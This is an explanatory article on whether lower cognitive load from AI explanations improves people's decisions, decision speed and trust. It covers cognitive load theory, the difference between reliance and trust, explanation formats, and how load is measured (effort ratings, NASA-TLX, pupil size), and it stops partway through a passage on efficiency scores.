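# Does lower cognitive load from AI explanations improve decisions, speed and trust?

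## What is cognitive load, and what is it supposed to do for people who use AI explanations?

Cognitive load is the demand that a task and its presentation place on working memory, the limited store in which people hold and combine information while they think. The idea comes from educational psychology. An AI explanation is information given with an AI system's output about why or how the system reached it. Researchers in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) adopted the idea of cognitive load because reading an explanation, understanding it and combining it with everything else that bears on the decision all take up working memory. Much of the writing on AI explanations assumes that those requiring less thought will also make people decide better, decide faster and trust the system more.

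A physician may have to decide from a chest X-ray whether a patient has Covid-19. An AI program has already classified the image as infected and, on a second copy, outlined in black the part of the lung that counted most toward that result. The classification is the AI's advice, and the outlined region is the explanation. The physician looks at both, and perhaps the rest of the X-ray, before making a final decision. Task performance is how often physicians' final decisions are correct, with whatever help they had, and decision time is how long they take to decide. Herm (2023), in *Impact of Explainable AI on Cognitive Load*, gave medical students a similar task, with explanations of a neural network, a program that learns to classify images from labeled examples. Such networks can be highly accurate, but people cannot trace how they produce a particular output, so developers have to produce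 the explanation separately.

### Working memory and the kinds of load

John Sweller, an educational psychologist at the University of New South Wales, gave the first full description of cognitive load theory in 1988. The theory distinguishes long-term memory, which has no practical limit, from working memory, which can handle only a few new items at once (estimates run from about four to about seven) and loses them within about 20 seconds unless the person rehearses them. These limits apply only to new information. In *Cognitive Architecture and Instructional Design* (2019), Sweller, van Merrienboer and Paas give the example of the word "characteristics." A practiced reader sees it as a single item, while someone learning to read English has to process many separate marks and how they relate to one another. Sweller and his colleagues call this kind of complexity element interactivity, the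 extent to which a person must process several items in relation to each other.

Intrinsic load comes from the complexity of the material itself, given what the person already knows. Whether a cloudy patch on an X-ray points to infection may depend on where it lies, what its edges look like and whether the other lung shows the same thing. A student has to keep all of these considerations in mind together. An experienced radiologist may recognize the whole pattern at once, so the same image imposes much less intrinsic load. According to Sweller and his coauthors, intrinsic load changes only if the task or the person's expertise changes.

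Extraneous load comes from how information is presented and from what the procedure makes the person do. In the case above, the outline is on a second copy of the X-ray, so the physician has to remember its position when moving from one image to the other. That effort doesn't help with the diagnosis. Putting the outline directly on the original removes the effort without making the medical problem any easier.

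The definition of germane load has been less settled. The term refers to the working memory resources that a person devotes to the intrinsic part of the task, such as the attention the physician gives to comparing the outlined patch with the rest of the lung. In 1998 Sweller, van Merriënboer and Paas counted it as part of total load and held that it replaced any extraneous load that better teaching materials removed. But that meant total load could never fall, and numerous experiments had recorded a fall. In the 2019 version, therefore, germane load adds nothing to the total and describes only where the resources go. The learning researcher Slava Kalyuga went further and argued that the concept may be redundant, a position quoted in *From Cognitive Load Theory to Collaborative Cognitive Load Theory*. *Precision Proactivity* (Lepine, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which applies the theory to financial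 professionals working with a chatbot, also analyzes only intrinsic and extraneous load.

A designer therefore needs to know which load to lower. Moving the outline onto the original X-ray lowers load, and so does hiding everything outside the outline, but hiding it removes material on which the correct answer may depend. Cognitive load theory recommends minimizing only the processing that is irrelevant to the task. It is also a theory of learning, so it predicts how well students gain knowledge they can use later. The physician has to make the right decision for this patient today and may learn nothing from it. Experiments are needed to determine whether a principle for teaching algebra also applies to decisions made with AI advice.

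### Demand and effort

Cognitive load differs from mental effort, which is the processing a person actually puts into a task. Paas and Van Merriënboer (1994), in *Instructional Control of Cognitive Load in the Training of Complex Cognitive Tasks*, illustrate the difference with two mazes, A and B, of which A is more complex. Maze A is more demanding, and people will often put more effort into it, but they might instead make little effort on A and try very hard on B. Performance is distinct from both load and effort, since people who try harder on A may do as well on it as on B, or better.

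The vocabulary varies between authors. Paas and Van Merriënboer called the demand "mental load" and used "cognitive load" for a broader construct that includes demand, effort and performance. They also treated a task's demand as the same for everyone, but in the 2019 account, which both helped write, it depends on the person's knowledge.

The distinction between load and effort matters for AI explanations because studies usually ask people to rate their effort and then infer the load from the ratings. Suppose the physician reports low effort after using the outlined region. The outline may have made the relevant part of the lung easy to find, or the physician may have seen that the program had an answer, accepted it and stopped looking. The rating would be the same in both cases, but only in the first did it become less demanding to read the X-ray properly. A high rating is also ambiguous,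 since the display may have been confusing or the physician may have taken unusual care. Paas and Van Merriënboer note that students can keep their performance constant by putting in more effort as load rises. Accuracy can therefore stay the same even when load changes.

### Trust and reliance

Trust and reliance are also different. In *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review of how people use automated systems, Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is a behavior, what the person does with the advice. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it. An operator may trust an automated system and still leave it off because there is no time to engage it or because setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Raees and Papangelis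 (2026) observe in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that a person may also have little trust in a system but have to rely on it anyway.

Overreliance means following the AI's advice when it is wrong, and underreliance means overruling it when it is right. A physician who accepts the program's classification of a healthy patient as infected is overrelying on it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes overreliance as typically unintentional, so the physician need not have decided to hand over responsibility. Reliance depends heavily on verification cost, the effort needed to check whether advice is correct. If checking the outlined patch takes five minutes and the waiting room is full, the physician may well not check.

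Neither the rate of agreement with the AI nor the rate of correct decisions is enough to tell these failures apart. Imagine 100 X-rays, of which the program classifies 90 correctly. One physician accepts every classification and gets 90 right, overrelying on the program in all ten errors. A second physician catches all ten errors but also overrules the program on ten X-rays where it was right. If there are only two possible answers, the second physician also gets 90 right. The two perform equally well but need opposite remedies. Raees and Papangelis therefore treat appropriate reliance as telling correct advice from incorrect advice in each case and acting accordingly.

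### Explanation formats

An explanation's format is its kind and layout, and an outlined region is only one example. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review, lists others, including text, statistical graphs, decision trees, color gradients and sets of rules. The table below applies the most common formats to the X-ray. The labels in quotation marks come from a classification that Herm adapted from work by Mohseni and colleagues.

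| Format | What it presents | In the X-ray case |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted region ("Why") | The parts of an image that mattered to this output | A black line encloses a patch of the lung |
| Feature weights ("Why") | How much each input counted for or against this output | A bar chart gives body temperature more weight than age, if the program also uses patient records |
| Counterfactual ("How-To") | A change to the input that would have produced a different output | A copy of the X-ray without the cloudy patch, which the program would classify as healthy |
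| Contrastive ("Why-Not") | Why the system did not give some other output | The features that counted against "healthy" |
| Similar examples ("What-Else") | Other inputs that lead to similar outputs | Several other X-rays that the program also classified as infected |
| Model overview ("How") | How the system works in general, across all inputs | The regions that the program tends to use in chest X-rays of every patient |
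| Text | Reasons in words, which can carry the content of any other format | A sentence about a cloudy area in the lower left lung |

Explanation formats differ in how much information they contain as well as how they look. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (Ahn et al., 2025) compares several formats for explaining decisions such as a loan refusal. A complete explanation lists all the causes of the refusal. A counterfactual explanation gives only the few changes to the applicant's circumstances that would have reversed it, and a contrastive explanation may compare the applicant with somebody who got the loan. The shorter formats give people less to process but also leave information out, so experiments that compare formats usually vary the information along with the cognitive load.

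### The three assumptions

Herm, in a review of the earlier literature, found papers that linked cognitive load to performance, to time and to trust, mostly without testing the links. Stated in full, the assumptions are these:

1. Lower cognitive load improves task performance: people's final decisions are more often correct.
2. Lower cognitive load shortens decision time: people reach their final decisions sooner.
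3. Lower cognitive load raises trust: people hold more strongly the attitude that the system can be depended on.

The claims that lower cognitive load improves decisions, speed and trust are causal. They go beyond the observation that people who report low effort also tend to be accurate, quick or trusting. Each claim could also be true without the others. A physician who accepts a wrong classification at a glance has decided quickly and may trust the program a great deal, but has misdiagnosed the patient. More trust is an improvement only if the system is trustworthy, and faster decisions are an improvement only if accuracy does not suffer too much.

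### Two steps, and a route around them

Applied to an explanation, each assumption combines two claims, that the explanation lowers cognitive load and that the lower load changes the outcome. This is called mediation, where one thing affects an outcome by changing something in between. Paas and Van Merriënboer had already placed cognitive load between instruction and learning in this way. Herm likewise hypothesizes that explanations reduce mental effort, and that reduced effort improves task performance and shortens the time taken.

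An explanation might not even reduce cognitive load. Herm argues that it does so by pointing to the relevant part of the image, so that users do not have to find it. But an explanation is also one more thing to look at. A physician who used to have only an X-ray now also has a classification and an outline, and has to work out how the three fit together.

An explanation can also affect decisions without changing cognitive load, because it carries information. If the black line encloses a shoulder bone, the physician learns that the program relied on the wrong part of the image and has a reason to doubt it. If the line encloses a cloudy patch that the physician had missed, the diagnosis may improve. Speed and trust can also change independently of load. A long text takes longer to read than a short one even when every sentence is easy, and an outline around the hospital's label in the corner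 of the image would damage trust even if it were easy to see.

In the simplest, linear case the arithmetic is short. Let *a* be the change in load that an explanation produces, *b* the change in the outcome for each additional unit of load, and *c* the effect that does not pass through load. The total effect of the explanation is then

total effect = (*a* × *b*) + *c*

In an invented example, an outline lowers load by 2 points on a rating scale, so *a* is −2. Each additional point of load lowers accuracy by 3 percentage points, so *b* is −3. The reduction in load therefore raises accuracy by 6 percentage points. If accuracy rises by 20 percentage points in all, the remaining 14 come from *c*, and a researcher who credited the whole gain to lower load would be wrong about most of it. If the outline were just as easy to read but misleading, with *c* at −25, load would fall by the same amount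 but accuracy would drop by 19 percentage points.

Comparing people who had an explanation with people who had none gives the total effect, and adding an effort rating gives an estimate of *a*. To find *b*, an experimenter has to change the load without changing the information. Half of the physicians might see the outline on the original X-ray and the other half on a separate screen. Or the experimenter could raise load without changing the explanation by adding a secondary task, such as remembering a string of digits while reading the scan. If the digits make decisions worse, load affects accuracy in that task. The experimenter would still need *a* to know whether a particular explanation removes at least as much load as it adds.

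## Where did the three assumptions come from, and who had tested them?

Before running an experiment, Herm reviewed existing research on AI explanations and cognitive load. The review covered three databases for information systems research (ScienceDirect, the AIS eLibrary and Web of Science) and two for computer science (the ACM Digital Library and IEEE Xplore). A publication matched the search if it contained a word beginning with "expla" or "interpreta," a term for AI such as "machine learning," and either "cognitive load," "mental load," "mental effort," "mental workload" or "cognitive capacity." Of the 2,814 matches, Herm kept the 17 that examined or discussed how explanations affect users' cognitive load.

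Twelve of the 17 papers only theorized about cognitive load. The other five reported narrow tests, which mainly compared one kind of explanation, or one software package, with a system that gave no explanation, all under simplified conditions. Buçinca and colleagues (2020), for example, used proxy tasks, in which participants do something other than make the real decision, such as predict the AI's output.

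The evidence was also uneven across the three assumptions. By 2023, the assumption about trust had a little support from Davis and colleagues (2020) and Karran and colleagues (2022), whose results Herm reads as implying that higher load slightly lowers people's trust and confidence. Kulesza and colleagues (2013) had provided early evidence on whether explanations reduce load at all, the step before any effect on trust. Herm found no empirical evidence on task performance or decision time.

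The search terms limit what these counts can establish. Herm's search would have missed studies that varied how much an explanation contained, then timed people or scored their answers, without using the term "cognitive load." The five search phrases also left out "information overload," although some papers Herm cites are based on that idea. The phrases also mix how demanding a task is with how much effort people put into it.

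### What the cited papers contain

Herm's source for the claim that lower load improves performance is another literature review. In *Human-AI Complementarity in Hybrid Intelligence Systems*, Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2021) asked when a person and an AI together do better than either alone. Schemmer (2023) reprinted the review as a chapter of a doctoral thesis, *From Competition to Complementarity*. The review covers 29 articles with 93 experimental conditions. Only 53 experiments reported enough to compare the pair with both the person alone and the AI alone, and the pair did better than both in 16 of them.

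The review by Hemmer and his coauthors does not analyze whether cognitive load affects performance. For future research, they propose letting people choose, case by case, whether to see the AI's recommendation or explanation, which would balance the load they take on. They hypothesize that having this choice improves joint performance. Nobody had tested this hypothesis, which is about the effect of the choice rather than the load. In their conclusion, they call on researchers to start measuring cognitive load.

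They come closer to the assumption in a passage on how an AI should communicate. They argue that designers should balance the amount of information, and cite Klapp, who held in 1986 that large volumes of information can act like noise, distraction or stress and lead to wrong judgments. Klapp was writing about information in general, decades before people had to read explanations of neural networks.

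Two experiments in the same review fit the assumption poorly. Carton and colleagues (2020) asked people to spot errors in the classification of toxic online comments. Some participants saw every word that had influenced the prediction highlighted, and others saw only the most important words highlighted. Accuracy was 52.4% with full highlighting and 52.6% with sparse highlighting, which is not a significant difference. If the sparse version was easier to use, that did not improve accuracy. Green and Chen (2019) had people make their own prediction before they saw the AI's, and performance improved. Schemmer and his coauthors suggest that people were thinking actively instead of passively accepting the AI's prediction, in which case more effort accompanied better decisions.

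For speed, Herm cites a review of cognitive biases, *How Cognitive Biases Affect XAI-assisted Decision-making* (Bertrand, Belloum and colleagues, 2022). The review analyzed 37 papers and found that biases influence how developers design explanations and distort the results when researchers evaluate explanations with users. It also found that explanations weaken some biases and strengthen others. The abstract mentions neither cognitive load nor decision speed, and the summary that Joshua Brand (2023) wrote under the same title for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute doesn't link the two. The claim about speed is therefore more likely a passing remark than a finding.

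Brand reports that analyzing an explanation is demanding and that some people trust the AI instead, which leads to overreliance. These people may well decide quickly, but only because they skip the analysis.

Herm also draws on psychology to support the link between load and time, citing Leppink and Pérez-Fuster (2019) and Otto and Daw (2019) for the observation that people experience longer tasks as more effortful. From this Herm derives the hypothesis that explanations requiring less effort will help people finish sooner. But this reverses the direction of the observation, in which time affects perceived effort. For example, a physician might rate a scan as tiring because it took four minutes. A correlation between ratings and times would fit either direction.

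The assumption about trust comes from a proposed experiment. In *Effect of Explainable Artificial Intelligence and Decision Task Complexity on Human-Machine Symbiosis*, Sultana and Nemati (2020) planned to vary explanations and the complexity of a decision, and see how both affected people's sense of "symbiosis," a working relationship in which person and machine understand each other. They took from earlier work that task complexity influences trust in an autonomous system and is related to mental workload. They had not yet run the experiment. *Impact of Explainable AI and Task Complexity on Human-Machine Symbiosis* (Sultana and Nemati, 2021) presented a causal model, but its abstract also reports no results. Herm cites this second paper for the suggestion that higher load reduces trust.

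Both links start from complexity, and neither runs from load to trust. Complexity could therefore make load and trust correlated even if neither affects the other. Suppose a physician reports more load and less trust in the program when reading ambiguous X-rays than when reading clear ones. Making the program's outline easier to see would lower the load, but trust might not change, because the X-rays would be just as ambiguous.

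Herm also found design frameworks that assume coarser information lowers load, and cites one of them. *A qualitative research framework for the design of user-centered displays of explanations* (Barda, Horvat and Hochheiser, 2020) covers machine learning predictions in healthcare, including pediatric intensive care. Qualitative research can show what clinicians want from a display, but it can't measure how much a coarser display lowers load. A display that condenses a dozen laboratory values into "high risk" is quicker to read, but it also hides any value that a physician would have recognized as a measurement error.

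Herm accurately presents all of these claims as assumptions or suggestions. But the citations add no evidence for them, and a reader who sees names and dates after a claim may think otherwise.

### The borrowed theories

The assumptions were plausible because they resemble claims from older theories. Cognitive load theory grew out of the design of teaching materials, and Herm takes from it the concern that too much or distracting information overburdens people. Researchers are still applying the theory to AI. *Overloaded minds and machines* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sets out a cognitive load framework for people working with AI, and Fred Paas, who helped develop the original theory, contributed to the framework.

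Cognitive load theory predicts how much students will remember later, but a physician needs to make a correct decision now. A slow explanation that teaches a lot could suit a medical student but not a physician with patients waiting.

Teaching materials, unlike AI advice, are also normally correct. A student who doubts every line of a worked example, a problem shown with its full solution, is probably wasting effort. AI advice is sometimes wrong, so checking it is part of the physician's task. If a designer treats this checking as extraneous load and removes it, physicians will find the explanation hard to challenge, even though they can follow it easily.

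Iris Vessey proposed cognitive fit theory in 1991 to explain why studies comparing graphs with tables had produced conflicting results about which was better. Graphs suit tasks that depend on relationships, such as seeing a trend, and tables suit tasks that require exact values. When the display doesn't match the task, people have to convert the information into a form they can use, which takes effort and makes mistakes more likely. Herm applies the theory to explanation formats and infers that an inappropriate format leads to poor performance.

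The theory supports a narrower claim than the assumption about performance. Removing a mismatch between format and task should lower load and improve decisions, but it doesn't follow that the format requiring the least effort will be best for every task. A designer applying the theory also has to specify the task. An outline on an X-ray shows which part of the image the program used, but the physician has to decide whether the patient is infected, and may find the outline very easy to read without being any closer to an answer.

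The third theory is information overload, which Sultana and Nemati name as a basis for their model. More information helps people decide until they can no longer process it all, and then their decisions get worse. Limited working memory is one reason to expect this decline. Herm's hypothesis about performance relies on the same idea, that people given too much information in a complex case either cannot understand it all or cannot work out which parts matter.

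People are overloaded only above some threshold, which the assumption that lower load improves performance leaves out. For example, a hypothetical physician can weigh six findings at once. Cutting a display from ten findings to six removes the overload and should improve the diagnosis. Cutting it from six to three lowers the load further, but removes evidence the physician could have used. Experiments are needed to find out whether people using AI explanations are above or below the threshold, and the answer probably varies with the explanation and the user.

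The theory also casts doubt on Herm's hypothesis that explanations lower load. In *Explanations that backfire* (2022), Ferguson, Franklin and Lagnado took the opposite view, that explainable AI can cause information overload. *Knowing (Not) to Know*, an article in *Information Systems Research*, lists overload among the possible drawbacks of explanations, citing 2021 work by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues. The other drawbacks it lists are errors of reasoning and a tendency to look for confirmation of what one already believes, either of which could occur without overload.

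### Novices and experts

Cognitive load researchers had found that guidance in teaching can help novices but do nothing for people who know the subject well, or even make them do worse. Kalyuga, Ayres, Chandler and Sweller named this the expertise reversal effect in 2003. For example, novices learn more from studying worked examples than from solving problems unaided, but as their knowledge grows, they learn more from solving problems. The effect also applies to layout. When a diagram and a text give similar information on separate pages, novices do best with the text moved into the diagram, while more knowledgeable learners do better with only one of the two.

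The usual explanation is that experts already have the guidance in long-term memory. Reading it again and reconciling it with what they know takes up working memory that they could have used for the problem. When a program outlines part of a pattern of infection that a radiologist already recognizes at a glance, the radiologist may likewise have to work out why it outlined that part and whether it matters that it left out the rest. The same outline helps a student who didn't know where to look.

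This effect is consistent with the idea that lower load improves performance, since the usual explanation is that experts do worse because their load has gone up. But it rules out treating load as a fixed property of a format. The change in load that an explanation produces (*a* in the notation introduced earlier) may be negative for students and positive for specialists, so an average over both groups could be near zero and describe neither. Studies of medical students, like Herm's, therefore can't show how the same explanations affect radiologists. Herm notes that the two groups may also want different things from an explanation, since novices tend to use it for support and to learn patterns, while experts tend to use it for verification.

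The effect may not carry over to AI. Many of the teaching studies measured load by asking learners how difficult a task was, and researchers disagree about how well such ratings reflect it. Some researchers attribute the effect to motivation instead, because people who find the guidance unnecessary may stop trying. The studies also measured learning rather than decisions. A specialist who gets nothing from an outline on most scans may still benefit when it marks something they overlooked.

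### How much testing there has been since

There are now many experiments on AI explanations. *Cognitive Decision Intelligence Framework for Explainable AI Systems*, a preregistered 2025 review of the cognitive processes that such experiments study, included 229 papers with human participants. By 2026, Haag could statistically pool results from many studies in a meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*. Haag started from the observation that people often assume explanations are beneficial, although the evidence is inconsistent. But if an experiment compares performance with and without an explanation and doesn't measure cognitive load, it leaves open whether load affected the result.

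For *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) searched five databases in May 2024 and retrieved 13,860 records. After removing duplicates and screening the rest, they had 274 papers on healthcare applications. They excluded 84 of these because nobody had evaluated the system with users. They also excluded studies in which a human had played the part of the AI, and studies whose participants lacked relevant knowledge, such as people without medical training judging breast cancer predictions. This left 82 papers.

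These criteria make the sample realistic, since every study had a working AI system and suitable users. They also exclude many laboratory experiments with members of the public, so the sample describes healthcare rather than the whole field. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues, writing about evaluation more generally, observe that most papers focus on measuring understanding, trust and performance. These include two of the outcomes in the three assumptions, trust and performance, but not cognitive load, the supposed cause.

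## How is cognitive load measured, and do the measures agree?

Researchers can't directly observe the load on a person's working memory, so they infer it from what the person reports, how well the person manages an extra task, or physical signs such as pupil size. Factors other than load also affect each of these measures.

### Single effort ratings

In 1992 Fred Paas introduced a single question that asks people how much mental effort they invested in a task. They answer on a nine-point scale from "very, very low" to "very, very high." Scheiter, Ackerman and Hoogerheide (2020), in *Looking at Mental Effort Appraisals through a Metacognitive Lens*, report that most research on cognitive load theory uses this question or a variant of it. Herm asked for a rating on a seven-point scale after every X-ray.

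The question takes seconds to answer, and people usually give higher ratings to more complex tasks. But its reliability is hard to establish. In early studies, people's ratings of successive problems scored 0.84 and 0.90 on a consistency index with a maximum of 1, but Scheiter and colleagues point out that repeating an identical question inflates this index. Asking again a week later, as one might with a personality test, doesn't help either, because the effort itself changes with practice and fatigue.

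The wording of the question also affects what people think they are rating. Koriat and colleagues found this when they asked people either how much study a text "required" or how much they "chose to invest." In the terms used here, the first question is about demand and the second is about effort. Most studies don't print the exact question, so readers often can't tell whether participants rated demand or effort.

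The timing of effort ratings also affects the scores. In *Timing and Frequency of Mental Effort Measurement* (2012), van Gog and colleagues compared one rating at the end of a series of tasks with the average of ratings given after each task. The single rating was higher, except when all the tasks were simple. People gave lower ratings if they knew beforehand that they would have to rate their effort. Ratings collected once per explanation format are therefore not directly comparable with ratings collected after every decision.

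A single rating also can't separate intrinsic from extraneous load. A physician who gives a scan 7 out of 9 may have had trouble with an ambiguous lung or with a confusing outline, and only the outline is the designer's fault. Klepsch and colleagues published a questionnaire in 2017 that asks about the kinds of load separately. Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025), in *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, recommend it, along with Paas's question, for studies of cognitive load. (HCI is human-computer interaction.)

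### NASA-TLX

The questionnaire they criticize, the NASA Task Load Index, comes from aviation research. *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, by Hart and Staveland, drew on ratings of ten workload-related factors in 16 experiments, which included simple laboratory tasks and aircraft simulations. The final version has six scales, each from 0 to 100. It has become the standard measure of workload in research on computer interfaces. *Synthetic TLX*, by Kuo, Morris and colleagues (2026), cites a count of 522 papers that used it between 2006 and 2024 at CHI, a leading conference in the field.

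In the original procedure, people also choose which scale in each of the 15 possible pairs contributed more to their workload. The number of times they choose a scale becomes its weight in the average. A scale can therefore have up to a third of the total weight, or none. The unweighted version, often called Raw TLX, skips this step and averages the six ratings.

The choice of version can change the result considerably. In *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies*, Pahr and Di Bartolomeo (2025) had seven people complete the full procedure after a chart-reading task. The same ratings averaged 65.29 with weights and 51.81 without, because the participants had given more weight to mental demand and time pressure. The sample is tiny, but the gap follows from the arithmetic and could occur in a study of any size. Pahr and Di Bartolomeo want researchers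 to keep the weights, which show what each person found taxing. Babaei and colleagues prefer the unweighted version, citing evidence that the weights add little.

Researchers need to report which version they use, and many don't. Babaei and colleagues examined a random sample of 75 CHI papers that measured workload and found only 14 that reported using the unweighted version and two that reported using the weighted one. They also found 22 terms for what the questionnaire was supposed to measure, including "cognitive load," "task difficulty" and "effort." They advise against treating workload and cognitive load as the same thing, since workload is a broader idea from engineering that can include physical exertion and time pressure.

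### Overlap with success and speed

Two of the six scales cause a problem for anyone testing whether lower load improves decisions or speed. People rate how successful they think they were on the performance scale, and how much time pressure they felt on the temporal demand scale. In the invented example below, a physician uses two displays of the same explanation and rates each.

| Scale | What it asks | Display A | Display B |
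|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | How much mental and perceptual activity the task required | 50 | 50 |
| Physical demand | How much physical activity it required | 10 | 10 |
| Temporal demand | How much time pressure the person felt | 30 | 60 |
| Performance | How successful the person thinks they were, from good (0) to poor (100) | 20 | 50 |
| Effort | How hard the person had to work to do as well as they did | 50 | 50 |
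| Frustration | How insecure, discouraged, irritated or stressed the person felt | 20 | 20 |
| **Unweighted total** | **Average of the six** | **30** | **40** |

The total is 10 points higher for display B only because the physician felt more rushed and less successful. The ratings for mental demand and effort were the same for both displays. If the physician was also discouraged by the poor result and raised the frustration rating to 50, the total for B would be 45. If a researcher then reported that the display with the lower load also made the physician feel more successful, the correlation would partly reflect the fact that the load total already includes the success rating.

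A simple example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that the six scales vary equally and are unrelated to each other. Each would still correlate with their average at 1/√6, or about 0.41, because it makes up a sixth of that average. Suppose also that people have a fair idea of how they did, so that their self-rated success correlates with their actual accuracy at 0.5, and that the other five scales are unrelated to accuracy. The NASA-TLX total would then correlate with accuracy at about −0.2 (0.41 × 0.5, negative because high scores on the performance scale mean poor performance). There would be a weak link between "load" and accuracy even though mental demand was unrelated to accuracy.

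The overlap with decision time is weaker because the temporal demand scale measures how rushed people feel, not how long they take. A physician with no patients waiting can spend a long time on a scan without feeling rushed. Under a deadline, however, the people who take longest are likely to feel the most pressure.

One remedy is to leave out the overlapping scales and analyze only mental demand or effort. Babaei and colleagues object that mental demand alone is not a valid measure of workload, and that researchers can't compare altered questionnaires across studies. But circularity is a more serious problem when testing the three assumptions. Researchers can report the standard total for comparison and use the separate scales to test whether load predicts accuracy or speed.

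Even that doesn't remove errors caused by the form's layout. Five of the scales run from low to high, while performance runs from good to poor. Someone who did well but marks the high end out of habit raises their workload score. Pahr and Di Bartolomeo found that answers on the performance scale varied widely, which they took as a sign of confusion.

### Ratings that follow from success

People's answers to a question about effort alone can still reflect how well they think they did. Scheiter and colleagues describe three experiments in which Raaijmakers and colleagues (2017) had students solve problems, then gave some of them false feedback before they rated their effort. Students told they had done badly reported more effort than students told they had done well, and the ratings of students given no feedback fell in between. The feedback came after the work was finished, so it could not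 have changed how much effort the students had put in.

People seem to judge their effort partly by the result, assuming that a task that went badly must have been hard. Physicians may likewise report low effort because they feel sure of a diagnosis. If confident physicians are also right more often, low effort ratings will correlate with correct decisions even when load has no effect on accuracy. A researcher who uses such ratings to estimate *b*, the effect of load on the outcome, may instead be measuring the effect of the outcome on the ratings.

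Withholding feedback until after people rate their cognitive load helps, but they still form their own impression of how they did. If experimenters change the load themselves, they need the ratings only to check that the change worked.

### Secondary tasks, pupils and brain activity

A secondary task measures load without asking people to rate it. For example, a physician might press a key at every tone while reading an X-ray. If the physician responds more slowly with one explanation format than with another, that format presumably leaves less working memory free. However, Kuo and colleagues note that listening for tones itself adds to the load. One physician may also ignore the tones and read the X-ray as carefully as ever, while another answers every tone and reads the X-ray less well, so researchers have to examine performance on both tasks together.

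Pupils widen when people process more information, and a camera-based eye tracker can record this from moment to moment without interrupting the task. Hudon et al. and Karran et al. have used pupil size to study AI explanations. Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. As tasks become more complex, alpha-band activity typically weakens toward the back of the head, and theta-band activity strengthens toward the front. Researchers have also tried heart rate variability and skin conductance, with conflicting results.

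These signals don't rely on people's own reports, but researchers still have to interpret them. Scheiter and colleagues point out that the signals reflect arousal, which emotion can also cause. A physician's pupils may widen because an outline is hard to interpret or because it encloses something alarming. Pupils also widen in dim light, so an explanation that darkens most of an X-ray could widen them without adding load. Physical responses also differ from person to person, so researchers need a resting measurement from each participant.

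Some researchers also measure cognitive load by decision time, treating longer times as a sign of greater effort. But if time is the measure of load, it can't also be the outcome that load is supposed to change.

### Do the measures agree?

The measures often agree that a complex task is more demanding than a simple one, but they agree less well on the smaller differences between presentations of the same material. Comparisons of explanation formats involve these smaller differences.

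Antonenko and Niederhauser (2010) had people read a hypertext article with or without short previews of the linked pages. With previews, EEG recordings indicated less load and readers learned more, but their effort ratings were the same. Paas and colleagues (1994) found the reverse: ratings differed between task designs, while heart rate variability differed only between working and resting. Korbach and colleagues (2017) added interesting but irrelevant details to a lesson. Higher difficulty ratings were associated with poorer learning, but effort ratings and pupil size were not. Scheiter and colleagues, who review all three studies, found none that had calculated how closely a person's ratings and physical signals rise and fall together from task to task, so it is unclear how far apart the measures are, or which is wrong when they differ.

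Questionnaires can also disagree with each other. Babaei and colleagues had 98 people type sentences using only the space bar, which they pressed when a moving highlight reached the right group of letters. The highlight stayed on each group for one second in the easy version and half a second in the hard one. Afterwards, they completed the unweighted NASA-TLX and the Multiple Resources Questionnaire, which has 17 questions about demands on particular abilities, such as short-term memory and visual attention. The two totals correlated at only 0.23, and neither was significantly higher for the hard version. The average NASA-TLX score was 52 for the easy version and 48 for the hard one.

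Babaei and colleagues conclude that neither questionnaire is sensitive enough, but the hard version may not have felt much harder than the easy one. To confirm that the versions differed in difficulty, they counted how many times the highlight moved for each character typed, which averaged 5.64 in the easy version and 11.81 in the hard one. But each move took half as long in the hard version, so a character took about 5.6 seconds in the easy version and 5.9 in the hard one. Each participant also tried only one version, so they had nothing to compare it with.

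The low correlation between the questionnaires is better evidence of a problem, though it doesn't show which questionnaire is causing it. The Multiple Resources Questionnaire includes questions about recognizing faces and identifying shapes by touch, which have little to do with typing.

### Trust, preference and proxy tasks

Some researchers judge explanations by asking users which one they trust or prefer, or by testing whether users can predict the AI's output. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether these methods predict how well people make real decisions. Participants saw 24 photographs of plates of food, each with the question of whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients. A simulated AI, which was right 75% of the time, explained its answers by either showing four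 similar plates or listing the main ingredients it had recognized. Everyone who received explanations saw one format in the first half and the other in the second.

In the proxy experiment, 183 people learned the true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide. They found the similar plates less mentally demanding than the ingredient lists (2.79 against 2.94 on a five-point scale) and trusted the AI more when it used them (3.55 against 3.40). For judging food, 62% preferred the AI with similar plates. But they predicted the AI's decisions with 64% accuracy in both formats.

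In the other experiment, 102 people judged the food themselves, 65 of them with the AI's recommendations and explanations. This time people trusted the ingredient lists more (3.68 against 3.44), and 63% preferred them. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the formats, but when the AI was wrong, people answered correctly 63% of the time with similar plates and 48% with ingredient lists. A designer who chose by trust or preference would have picked the format that led to more overreliance. Each person saw only three AI errors per format, but Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

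The experiment with real decisions is strong evidence against using trust or preference as a substitute for performance. The two experiments are weaker evidence about effort ratings, because Buçinca and colleagues report mental demand only for the proxy task. The format that people found less demanding in that task led to better decisions in the other experiment when the AI was wrong, which fits the assumption that less demanding formats improve performance. But the other experiment had different participants and a different task, and since preferences reversed between the two, ratings of demand might have reversed too.

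A small follow-up suggests that measuring can change what people do. Eleven people made the same food decisions while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the similar plates, as people had in the proxy experiment. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that talking about the explanations made participants think about them more carefully.

### Combining effort and performance

Paas and Van Merriënboer proposed a single score in 1993 for how well people perform relative to the effort they report. Performance and effort are in different units, so both first have to become z-scores, which express how many standard deviations a value lies above or below the average for the whole study. With *zP* for performance and *zR* for rated effort, the efficiency score is

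E = (*zP* − *zR*) / √2

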